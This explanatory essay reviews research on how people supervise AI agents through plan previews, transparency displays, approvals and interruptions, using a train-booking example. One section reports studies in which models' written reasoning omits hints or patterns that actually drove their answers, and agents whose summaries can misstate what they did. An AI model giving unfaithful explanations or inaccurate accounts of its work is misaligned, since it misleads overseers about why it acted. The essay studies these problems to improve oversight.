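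A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. He and colleagues found that 235 of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, about a third, still ended in a wrong result. In roughly half of those failures, the agent used the right tool but got a detail wrong. In most of the rest, it failed to produce a valid tool call. Plans with a mismatched action or wrong details (rated 3 or 4) succeeded 59% of the time, not far below the 67% for top-rated plans. Only plans with the two lowest ratings nearly always failed.

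Reviewing plans also raised people's mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and lowered their confidence in the plan. The group that did both kinds of checking took long enough that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected 30.

Two features of the study's design limit how far its findings apply to other agents. All three risky tasks had flawed plans and all three safer ones had correct plans, so the study can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan. The flaws were also technical, such as two actions in one step or a missing search for the full card number. Participants had a tutorial on the plan format, but the tasks weren't their own. Someone reviewing a plan for their own trip would be checking whether it matches what they want, and may well be better at finding that kind of mistake.

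### Better tools for editing plans

If people edit plans badly, better editing tools might help. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* with AMBIPOM, a program that draws a plan as a diagram of linked steps and gives each step to a specialised agent, such as one for search or arithmetic. Thirteen people at an industry research lab who used language models at least daily each worked on eight questions, one of which asked for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball award winners. Each question came with a plan that could contain errors.

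Every participant worked on four questions in each of two versions, and about half started with each version. In the basic version, they could edit steps and links by hand or ask in words for the whole plan to be redone. In the full version, they could also select part of the plan and describe a change to it, or merge and split steps, with or without the model's help.

| | Basic version | Full version |
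|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71% | 63% |
| Completeness of the final plan (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. The gap in correct answers was four tasks out of 52, too small to show that the tools did harm. Both versions included a review, so the study can't show whether reviewing a plan works better than running it without review. The final plans earned nearly full marks for completeness, yet about a third of the answers were wrong, which repeats the pattern from *Plan-Then-Execute*.

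Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running it, and the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later, as they tired, they began accepting results that looked plausible. All sessions lasted under three hours, and someone who reviews agents' plans every working day has more reason to stop checking.

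Even after a user spots an error, the model may repair the plan badly. In a separate test without participants, He, Kim and colleagues introduced errors into plans for solving maths problems and gave the model correct instructions for fixing them. The revised plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but 55% of the time when it rewrote only a selected part without seeing the rest. When the error was a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%. A user may prefer to change only one part because the rest of the plan stays the same, but the new part has to fit the steps around it.

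### Wrong days and fare rules

Suppose the Friday agent shows this plan:

1. Move Friday's meetings to next week and tell everyone.
2. Find a train on Saturday morning.
3. Buy the cheapest ticket.

A user who wants to leave on Thursday will probably notice "Saturday" in the plan within seconds and change it. They need no training because they know which day they want to travel.

Reviewers can't tell from the plan's third step that the cheapest ticket is nonrefundable and valid on only one train. The plan doesn't include the fare rules because the agent hasn't opened the booking page yet.

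A preview can catch an error only if the error appears in the text and the user knows enough to recognise it:

| Error in the Friday task | Does it appear in the plan? | Would the user recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks for trains on the wrong day | Yes | Yes |
| It buys the ticket before the client has agreed | Yes, in the order of the steps | Perhaps |
| It moves the meetings but forgets to tell everyone, because one step holds both actions | Yes, but the step looks fine | Rarely |
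| The ticket can't be refunded | No | Yes, if the agent showed it |

The flight task in *Plan-Then-Execute* shows that a plan the researchers rated as correct can still have the wrong date. The request was for flights tomorrow but mentioned an important meeting next Wednesday, and the agent's plan kept "tomorrow" and left out the meeting. A real traveller might have noticed the conflict, but the participants were working from someone else's instructions.

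Builders can move some errors from the bottom of the table to the top by having the agent look up trains and fares, which does no harm, before it writes the plan. The third step can then read "Buy the £38 ticket for the 18:10 on Thursday, no refunds". Builders can also ask the user for a day and a price limit before showing any plan, as the pilots' experience suggests, so that the user has something of their own to compare it with.

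### When a preview is worth reading

A preview is worth the user's attention if

f × d × L > c

where f is the chance that the plan contains a fault, d the chance that the user catches it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of reading the plan. Better models reduce f. He, Kim and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans, plus 16 that the software couldn't read, while GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty ones and GPT-5-mini only 5.

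Suppose a wrong ticket costs $60, reading a plan takes $3 worth of attention, and the user catches one fault in five, which is about the highest rate at which people distrusted a flawed plan they couldn't edit. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's fault rate, reading saves 0.255 × 0.2 × $60 = $3.06 per plan, barely more than the attention it takes. At GPT-5-mini's rate, it saves 30 cents, or $1.35 if the user catches nine faults in ten. If a fault in a GPT-5-mini plan could lose a $5,000 contract, reading would be worth $25 at the lower catch rate. These figures leave out the good plans that users spoil, which would make previews less worthwhile. They also assume that plans for trips go wrong as often as plans for answering questions.

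By this calculation, short previews are better. If the agent shows only the day, the price and the people it will write to, reading the preview might cost 20 cents instead of $3, which would make it worthwhile even for the ticket. A preview of every step takes longer to read and mostly adds technical detail, which people are bad at checking. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* complained that the plans were far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see all of them.

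### Plans that change during the run

Neither recent study tests long runs. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* couldn't change the plan once execution had started, and AMBIPOM's tasks took about eight minutes each. Plans change in work that lasts hours. For example, Layton and colleagues note that flight crews rarely follow their original plan exactly.

An agent that works for a day could show the user a plan with a few broad steps, but this would leave most decisions open. Few users would read a detailed plan, and it would soon be out of date. If compaction drops the plan's wording, the agent may also depart from the plan without any sign. The user's approval of the plan is then weak evidence that they would approve of what the agent does later in the day.

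Some of these problems can be fixed. The harness can store the approved plan separately, compare each change with it, and tell the user only when a change affects something they care about, such as the day, the price or who gets a message. One AMBIPOM participant asked for a display of what had changed after each revision. Showing the predicted tool call beside each step, as He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest, would have revealed the economy class, but this works only for steps that don't depend on earlier results. Systems such as Cocoa let the user rewrite later steps after seeing early results, so review continues during the run. For purchases and messages, though, an approval request just before the action has an advantage over any preview, because by then the agent knows details such as the fare.

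### Testing whether previews help

A fair test of previews needs participants who know what they want. Researchers could ask each person to describe a trip they want to take, including the days, the budget and anything they would hate, and then give the agent only a short request like the one in the Friday task. They would plant three kinds of fault: a misreading of the person's wishes, a technical flaw in the plan, and a problem that arises only during the run. Each kind would appear once in 40 plans, because people who expect frequent faults read more carefully than real users do.

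Participants would work under one of four arrangements:

- The agent starts at once.
- The agent shows a plan, which the user can edit.
- The user first writes down a day and a price limit, and then sees the plan.
- The agent shows no plan but asks for approval once, just before it pays.

The last arrangement matters because users could often spend the same minute of attention on something other than a preview. The researchers would count the harmful errors that got through, the good plans that users spoiled, and the seconds each user spent. To distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 20%, they would need about 80 faults of each kind in each group. With 20 trips per person, that means at least 160 people per group. In half of the runs, the agent would also have to change its plan midway, so that the researchers could measure how much of the original approval still applied.

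If previews caught the misread wishes and the single approval caught the bad fares, builders would have reason to use both and keep each short. If the single approval also caught the misread wishes without requiring more attention, a preview would be hard to justify for jobs as small as booking a train.

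## Does seeing what an agent is doing help people supervise it?

A plan preview goes out of date as soon as the agent meets something the plan didn't cover. The user then depends on what the screen shows about the agent's work. Teaming researchers have run a long series of experiments on what it should show.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the model behind many of these experiments. Chen and colleagues developed it for the US Army Research Laboratory, with robots and planning software in mind. They treat transparency as a quality of the interface, and use Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person needs to know, to list what the machine needs to show. They also drew on the belief-desire-intention architecture, so in this case human factors researchers did use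 multi-agent work.

| Level | What the display shows | On the Friday task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Two meetings moved, client's meeting moved to Monday. Next: buy a ticket for the 18:10 on Thursday." |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints behind them | "Thursday, because you moved that evening's dinner to lunchtime. I took the client's 'Friday is tricky, let me see' as a yes." |
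| 3 | Expected results, chance of success and uncertainty | "You will be home by 21:00. The £38 is not refundable, and the client may still refuse." |

Level 1 shows only that the meeting was moved, so the mistake about the client isn't visible there. The reasons reveal the mistake, and the expected results show its consequences.

Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues say theirs need not. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. A user who glances at their phone during a meeting could decide about the ticket from "£38, no refunds, client not confirmed" without reading why the agent chose Thursday.

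Chen and colleagues say a transparent display should lower people's trust in an unreliable agent. They want people to accept the agent's advice when it is right (proper use) and override it when it is wrong (proper disuse). They call overriding good advice disuse and accepting bad advice misuse. They also expect a fuller display to take longer to read, although the machine can save the operator some work by calculating the likely outcomes.

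In a model by Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers who compared a machine teammate with a good autopilot, the machine conveys information about itself and also its understanding of the person, including who is responsible for which task. A simulated robot mule built for Army research did a little of this by displaying its estimate of what its squad was doing. The Friday agent could show "You are busy until 15:00, you dislike early trains, and you are going to phone the client yourself." A user who does not intend to phone the client could see from that line that nobody is going to make the call, which a description of the agent's own work would not show.

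### What the experiments found

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants command a mix of unmanned vehicles. A planning agent recommended one plan for each mission and offered a second as a fallback. Participants completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The lowest level showed basic plan information, the middle level added the agent's reasons, and the highest also added projections and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because it didn't account for outside information such as the commander's intent. The user of a language-model agent is in a similar position when they know something about a client that the agent doesn't.

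Performance and trust both rose with each level of transparency, and participants took no longer and reported no more workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the same model, reports that participants were best at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels. It also describes a close replication by Stowers and colleagues, in which people again made the best decisions with the fullest display but took longer to make them.

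A later experiment found a more uneven benefit. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles in 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel, how easily others could spot it, and conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed how the Recommender had calculated each score, which conditions it had counted and which vehicle it rated better on each factor.

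| | Weights only | Full working |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

When the display showed the Recommender's full working, people made about four more correct decisions per hundred missions, nearly all by accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. They also trusted the Recommender more, although it was no more reliable. With either display, they still accepted about seven bad recommendations per hundred, and those matter most for an agent that buys non-refundable tickets.

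When the Recommender overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from its chart. People had to compare the chart with the map to notice this, and many evidently didn't. In practice missions without the Recommender, they had chosen correctly about 83% of the time, roughly the same as they did later with its advice and the weights-only display. The advice seems to have helped only when people could see how the Recommender reached it.

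About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Its advice was correct 90% of the time under the higher label and 60% under the lower one, but seeing the labels made no difference to the students' overall accuracy. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice under the lower label and only 64% under the higher one. They also accepted more of the correct advice under the higher label, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

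How closely people check advice also depends on how reliable they expect it to be. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants beforehand how reliable a program's advice would be. A more detailed display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the program was often wrong, but not when they knew it was usually right. The same display may therefore help people less when they supervise agents that make fewer mistakes.

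Adding detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. In the RoboLeader convoy experiments, participants were less complacent when the program gave a reason for a new route, such as dense fog ahead, than when it gave none. But participants who were also told how old the information was ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour") were as complacent as those given no reason. They also reported more trust and chose worse routes than participants who saw only the reason. An hour-old warning was hard to interpret, since the fog could have cleared or spread.

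### What the reviews agree on

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the broadest review, covering 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. Transparency tended to help when people judged an agent's proposals, or supervised it and could step in. Only two studies recorded a rise in workload from the added information. Evidence that people understood the situation better was more mixed, and several of the nine studies that measured this found no effect.

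Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who weren't experts in the task, often students. Skraaning and Jamieson instead tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Displays for individual pieces of automated equipment sped up the operators' responses and lowered their workload. The researchers then introduced an agent that ran a plant-wide start-up by itself, with separate displays of its past and current activities. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations in the process and did less of their own checking. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of a user watching a panel while an agent works through a long task alone.

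Every experiment in the review also added information cumulatively, so people who saw expected results also saw the reasons. None of the experiments tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a display could leave out the reasons. This gap matters more for language-model agents than it did for older machines, because the reasons are the least dependable part of what a language model reports.

### What an agent's user can see

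Agent builders offer four main kinds of display, which differ in where the information comes from:

| Display | Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The harness | Every tool call and its result | Why the agent made the call, and side effects that the tool doesn't report |
| Live view of a browser | The browser | The page the agent is using now | Work done through other tools, or while nobody is watching |
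| Step summary | Usually the model | What the agent did, in a few words | Anything the model leaves out |
| Visible reasoning | The model, sometimes in shortened form | Reasons and expectations | Influences the model doesn't mention |

A log or a live view provides roughly level 1. Gegoff and colleagues did not test level 1 by itself because it had consistently given poor results. A user who watches an agent click through a travel site learns little about whether its choice of train is sensible.

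User studies of language-model agents give only modest evidence that watching an agent work helps people supervise it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, checking each action didn't improve results overall, but it helped on a task about a trip to Japan, where people could recognise a wrong itinerary without technical knowledge. Magentic-UI's users caught some mistakes in the live browser view, but the study had no comparison group without that view. AMBIPOM's users checked less carefully as they tired.

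Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of several language-model agents and used them at work. As developers, they wanted full logs of what each agent did, which tool it picked and what it knew at the time. One explained that the information an agent has when it makes a decision could be a source of corruption. Some preferred to give ordinary users a short summary and a plain statement of what the system can't do.

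The "catch-22" of the title came from a participant who considered transparency crucial to long-term trust but thought that new customers first want proof that the system works. Builders may therefore add transparency only once people already depend on the product. Another participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, people can use a log to explain the failure, but it is too late for a display that could have helped them prevent it.

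These are the opinions of 13 early enthusiasts at one company, and nobody tested whether their preferred displays help anyone find an error. Several also treated trust as the purpose of transparency. A reassuring summary of unreliable work would meet that goal, but by Chen and colleagues' older standard it would be a cause of misuse. One participant's team had shown users the model's estimate of its confidence and considered letting them hide less confident replies. The Recommender experiment suggests that confidence labels mainly change which mistakes people make.

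### Deciding when to show it

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of transparency levels in recent design work. It covers what an agent communicates, when, and whether by sight, sound or touch. The paper divides the content into three transparency levels based on Endsley, and the timing depends on whether the message concerns an immediate action, a short sequence of steps or a long-term goal. It applies this scheme to bystanders near a machine, to people and agents sharing a job, and to joint control of a single task, such as writing a play with a language model.

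Chen and colleagues put goals and proposed actions at level 1 of their transparency scale, whereas Li and colleagues put goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3. The line "Next: buy a ticket" would be at the bottom of one scale and the top of the other. Designers should therefore specify the information they want shown, rather than ask for "level 3 transparency". Van de Merwe and colleagues report that an earlier review attributed some of the conflicting results to experimenters interpreting the levels differently.

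Li and colleagues recommend giving people reasons and projections while they plan or face high uncertainty, and brief status messages during execution, when too much information can get in the way. That advice suits a driver or factory worker with seconds to react better than it suits the Friday agent, which buys the ticket during execution. Buying the ticket is its most expensive step, and the user has time to think about it. Li and colleagues also suggest tracking the user's gaze to adjust the amount of detail. But an agent's user has often left the screen, so the agent would do better to save its detail for the few moments when it needs their attention.

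### When the stated reason is not the real one

The older displays showed what the machine had actually computed. If the chart showed that the Recommender had included rain but missed the storm, that was what had happened, because the experimenters had built the chart and the errors to match. Operators could misread or ignore such a display, but they didn't have to wonder whether it was accurate.

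A language model's explanation of a choice is also text the model generated, and it may not mention everything that affected the choice. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations gave reasons based on the content of the question and didn't mention the pattern.

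In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers ran a related test on newer models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They added hints about the answer to the questions. In most cases where a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

Both tests used short questions, and companies have since replaced the models, so the rate of omission may differ for today's agents. Written reasoning can be informative, especially when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without working through it in text. But the user can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning is complete.

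Suppose a travel site labels the 18:10 train "Recommended", and the agent chooses it because of the label. The agent explains that the train arrives at a convenient time, which is true. The user will check the arrival time, find that it is fine, and approve a train that costs £15 more than the next one. The explanation has directed the user's attention to the sound part of the decision. In the smart-lock experiment, people likewise overlooked faults on topics that the assistant had asked them about.

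A developer can test a stated reason by changing what the agent sees. In this example, the developer would run the choice 20 times with the "Recommended" label and 20 times without it. If the agent picked the 18:10 in 18 runs with the label and 9 without it, the label affected the choice, regardless of the agent's explanations. Repeated runs are necessary because a single changed answer could be chance. This test helps someone building an agent, but a user deciding about one ticket can't run it.

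### Exact records

A reasonable reply is that the user doesn't need the agent's reasons if its actions are on record. The harness can log exactly what the agent sent, when it sent it, and what came back. If the agent reports that the client has agreed, the user can check the client's actual words in the log. The agent can misreport the client's message in its summary, but it can't change the log as long as the builder doesn't give it write access.

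The same method can replace part of level 2. The harness can also record exactly what text it gave the model before each decision. If compaction had dropped an instruction and the agent hadn't read it again elsewhere, the agent can't have been following it. If Summer Yue's diagnosis was right, such a record could have shown why her email was deleted. It would show what the agent could have taken into account, but not what it gave weight to.

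Some level 3 information can also come from records. Ordinary software can read the refund rules from the booking page and the guest list from the calendar, and display "not refundable" or "this will email nine people" without asking the model for a prediction. But any estimate of how a client is likely to react would still come from the model.

Exact records have drawbacks too. Most users won't read a log of several hundred tool calls, so someone has to choose what to show them. If a model chooses, its summary can leave things out, just as its reasons can. A fixed rule is safer for actions the builder can list beforehand, such as payments, messages to other people and deletions. Records are also poor at showing what the agent failed to do. For example, a log wouldn't flag that the agent never opened the client's second email.

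For the ticket, the best display is probably a short one made mostly from records: "18:10 Thursday, £38, no refunds. Client's last message: 'Friday is tricky, let me see.'" The user can see at once that the client hasn't agreed. The agent's explanation can go underneath, labelled as its own account.

### Better supervision or more confidence

Asking people how aware they feel can't show whether such a display works. In an experiment described by Van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency improved people's answers to factual questions about the situation but didn't change their ratings of their own awareness. Those ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. So researchers should pause the agent partway through and ask users questions that have right answers, such as whether the client has agreed or what happens if they cancel the ticket.

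They also have to count good and bad actions separately. Tatasciore and colleagues did this with two measures from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good actions that people approve, and F is the share of bad actions they approve. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling good actions from bad. A negative c means they lean towards approving.

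Suppose users approve 85% of good purchases and 28% of bad ones without a new display, and 95% and 50% with it. Their d′, which measures how well they tell good purchases from bad, is about 1.62 without the display and 1.64 with it. The display makes them readier to approve but no better at telling the two apart. In the Recommender experiment, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 while c, for which lower values mean a stronger tendency to agree, fell from −0.25 to −0.39. The full working therefore improved people's judgement and also made them readier to agree.

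Researchers should also ask users to rate their confidence in each decision. If the display raises average confidence from 70% to 85% while the share of correct decisions stays at 75%, users have gone from slightly underconfident to overconfident and will probably check less next time.

As in a test of previews, bad actions should be rare, so the experiment needs many participants. To distinguish an 83% rejection rate from a 73% rate, researchers would need about 265 bad actions per display. If each person reviewed 40 actions, two of them bad, that would take at least 133 people per display.

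The most informative comparison would use bad actions whose cause the researchers planted, such as the "Recommended" label on an overpriced train. One group would see the agent's stated reasons beside each purchase. Another would see only the action, the relevant records and the consequences, the combination of levels 1 and 3 that the older experiments didn't test. If the group that saw the reasons approved more of the overpriced trains, and did so more confidently, builders should stop putting the agent's explanation first.

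## Can a person interrupt, redirect and approve a running agent?

Spotting a bad purchase on the screen helps only if the user can still prevent it, which depends on how directable the agent is. Before the work starts, the user can set limits on what the agent may do. During the work, they can approve or refuse each action, or step in when something looks wrong. After an action, they can only correct it, which works for a calendar entry but not for a non-refundable ticket.

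Switching off the Friday agent to stop it from writing to the wrong client also ends its search for trains. A more directable agent lets the user cancel that email, or hold all outgoing mail, while the search continues. Zhu and colleagues ask for explicit ways to override or adjust an agent at any point. Mirsky and colleagues want users to be able to constrain an agent without specifying every action, and suggest extending a drone-planning method to an agent's tools, resources and scope.

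### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers distinguish two ways of supervising automation. Under management by consent, the automation does not act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can act on its own, and the pilot steps in to stop it. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, consent is level 5 and exception begins at level 6. A coding agent that asks before every command works by consent. If its user turns on automatic approval and keeps only the stop button, it works by exception.

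When nobody is paying attention, an approval request holds up the work, whereas a notice lets it go ahead unreviewed.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot approves, mostly because it kept pilots in control. When time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less, their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects. This suggests that pilots find giving consent takes a lot of attention, but a survey of preferences can't measure how much. Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point.

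Consent also protects people less than they may expect. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. In each descent, either the instructions from air traffic control contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation implemented them wrongly. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They were worst at noticing bad implementation, and most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do next.

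An agent's user can also approve an action without knowing everything it will do. Suppose the user approves "move the client's meeting" and the calendar tool also emails nine guests. If the approval prompt mentions only the move, the user has no chance to object to the emails.

Supervising by exception depends on the person noticing a problem in time. Stepping in early seems fussy because nothing has gone wrong yet, but a person who waits has to take over in the middle of a problem. Endsley and Kaber's participants recovered worse from failures when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves, and people who supervise by exception are usually not carrying them out.

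With language-model agents, the evidence for asking about everything is weak, since checking each action didn't improve results overall in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

### Dropping a goal cleanly

Multi-agent researchers treat stopping an agent as a change to one of its recorded goals. The agent can suspend the goal, keeping what it needs to resume later, or abort it permanently, in which case someone has to deal with any half-finished work. Both are easier in a belief-desire-intention agent, because the program can look up which steps belong to which goal.

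Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, use a language where a programmer gives a goal a success condition and a failure condition. When a goal could go no further, the original language discarded it without recording whether it had succeeded or failed. Archibald and colleagues therefore gave each task a status of pending, active, success or failure.

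In an example from Archibald and colleagues, a drone has to retrieve an object and can try three routes. If a sensor fails, it returns to base. If the engine fails, it lands, parks and sends its coordinates to a person who can collect it. The programmer writes these cleanup steps into the plan beforehand, including the message to the human teammate. Archibald and colleagues also estimate how much of a task is complete. This estimate can fall, for example from 75% to 40% when an action fails and the agent switches to a longer plan. They checked the design with formal verification on a model with 44 states and didn't test it with people.

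The drone gives up a goal because of a fault, but the same structure would work when a person orders an agent to stop. In the Friday task, the goal "move the meetings" would come with a plan for abandoning it, in which the agent writes to everyone it has already asked and restores the calendar entries. A suspended goal needs less cleaning up, but the agent has to check what has changed before it resumes, since the cheap fare may be gone.

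A language-model agent's goal usually exists only as text in the conversation. Unless the harness keeps a separate record of the goal, the goal's status does not change when the user types "stop".

### What has to happen when a message arrives

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out 30 decisions that the builder of a harness has to make, with a rule and a test for each. Several of them concern what happens when a user speaks up while the agent is working. An interruption goes roughly like this:

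1. The harness receives the message and has to decide when the model will see it. It can hold the message until the agent has finished, or add it before the next model call. If it holds "Saturday, not Thursday" until the end, the agent may buy the Thursday ticket first.
2. If the model is in the middle of a reply, the harness can throw the reply away. This is the easiest moment to interrupt, because under Joshi's rules only actions that read information can start before the reply is complete.
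3. If a tool is running, the harness can try to stop it, but the action may already have taken effect. The harness has to record whether each action finished, never started or has an unknown outcome.
4. If an approval request is open, the harness has to withdraw it. Otherwise a late click on "allow" can set off an action in a task that the user has stopped.
5. If the agent has started other agents as helpers, they have to stop too, and learn who stopped them.
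6. Someone decides what to keep and what to undo.
7. The harness tells the model what actually happened, and the model revises the plan.

Redirecting a running agent is wasteful if the server throws away everything it has processed. In *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), while the model is still reading a program's code, a user asks the coding agent to leave the program's interface alone. The server should keep the abandoned plan's output from reaching the user but retain the code it has already processed, because the new plan needs it too.

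The sixth step, rollback, is the hardest. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes it as returning the agent to an earlier saved state and running a compensating action, where one exists, for each effect that has already occurred. Deleting a calendar entry exactly reverses its creation, but no action exactly reverses sending an email.

The wording of the message a model receives after an interruption matters. Joshi lists a failure in which the user stops a task while an approval request is open, and the harness sends the model a message saying that the user denied the action and that it should not retry, although the user may only have wanted to pause.

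Joshi tested these rules on his own harness. Of his 30 checklist items, 11 held, 14 didn't and he left 5 untested. In one test he pressed the stop key during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and had its effect. Joshi scored only his own system, so the results don't show how common such faults are, though a builder is fairly credible when he reports his own system's failures. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, reject and cancel functions of six open-source agent frameworks and found that none worked entirely as promised.

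### Stopping the Friday task after two emails

Suppose an agent is asking five people to move their Friday meetings to Monday. It has sent two emails and moved those two calendar entries, and the harness has just handed the third email to the mail service. A helper agent has found a train and is waiting for permission to buy the ticket. The client, one of the two people the agent has not yet emailed, phones to say that Friday's meeting has to go ahead. The user presses stop.

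| Work | State when the user stops | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Emails 1 and 2 | Sent | Record them as sent |
| Email 3 | Handed over, no confirmation yet | Record the outcome as unknown, and look in the sent folder before any retry |
| Emails 4 and 5 | Not started | Record them as not sent |
| Two calendar entries | Moved to Monday | Leave them until the user decides |
| The ticket | Waiting for approval | Withdraw the request and tell the helper that the user stopped the task |

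A harness that displays only "Task cancelled" would mislead the user, because at least two colleagues now believe that their meetings are on Monday. If the harness also gives the model no record of the messages already sent, and the user later types "carry on", the agent may write to the same people twice.

A good harness gives the model the facts in the table, so the agent can ask a specific question: "Two people have my request to move to Monday, and a third may have it. Should I tell them Friday stands, or keep those changes and leave only the client's meeting alone?" The user may well choose the second option and travel after the client's meeting, in which case stopping the agent changes one part of the plan.

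The answer may also come hours later. By then one colleague has accepted Monday and given the Friday slot to somebody else. If the agent restores the old entry without reading the reply, it makes a second mistake while trying to fix the first. The drone had a fixed routine for an engine failure, but how to correct an email depends on what other people have done since it was sent.

A delay before sending would have made all of this easier. If the harness had held the five emails for ten minutes and the client had phoned within that time, the user could have stopped all of them.

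### Benchmarks that interrupt agents

Zou, Miao and colleagues (*When Users Change Their Mind*, 2026) built InterruptBench to measure how well agents adapt to new instructions. They took 165 tasks on replica websites, including a shop, a map and a forum, and rewrote each so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. A simulated user then sent a message that added, revised or withdrew a requirement, by default about 60% of the way through the work.

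The table gives the share of tasks that met the user's final wishes when the message added a requirement, worked out from the paper's counts:

| Model | Never received the message | Received it partway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

Agents did most of their adapting within about ten actions of the user's message. When an agent failed, it was often because it accepted the message without changing what it had already done. In one task, the user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start at a place called Randyland. In one run, the agent changed the starting point on the map and recalculated the route. In another, it acknowledged the message but left the old starting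 point in the form, so its answer was about the wrong trip.

Redirecting an agent also costs money. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 1,700 more tokens (pieces of text) per task when a requirement was added, while Opus wrote about 140 more. In a separate test that spread the missing information over several messages, Opus's score rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, while DeepSeek did no better with three messages than with two.

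The agents in the first column never received information they needed, so the table shows that a message helps, but not how much worse a late message is than a complete request at the start. The coding results in *SWE-INTERACT* suggest that this gap can be large. InterruptBench's messages also never invalidate earlier work, so no agent had to write to a colleague to retract something. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may adapt better.

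Zou, Miao and colleagues also report that a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that performance dropped severely when users interrupted models mid-reasoning. That study used language tasks in which the model changed nothing in the outside world. A benchmark for the Friday case would have to stop the agent halfway, ask it what it had done, and score both whether its account was accurate and the state it left behind.

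### What users do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of all actions about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

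Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work Claude does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In the older terms, users seem to move from consent to exception as they gain experience. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are defensible, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption.

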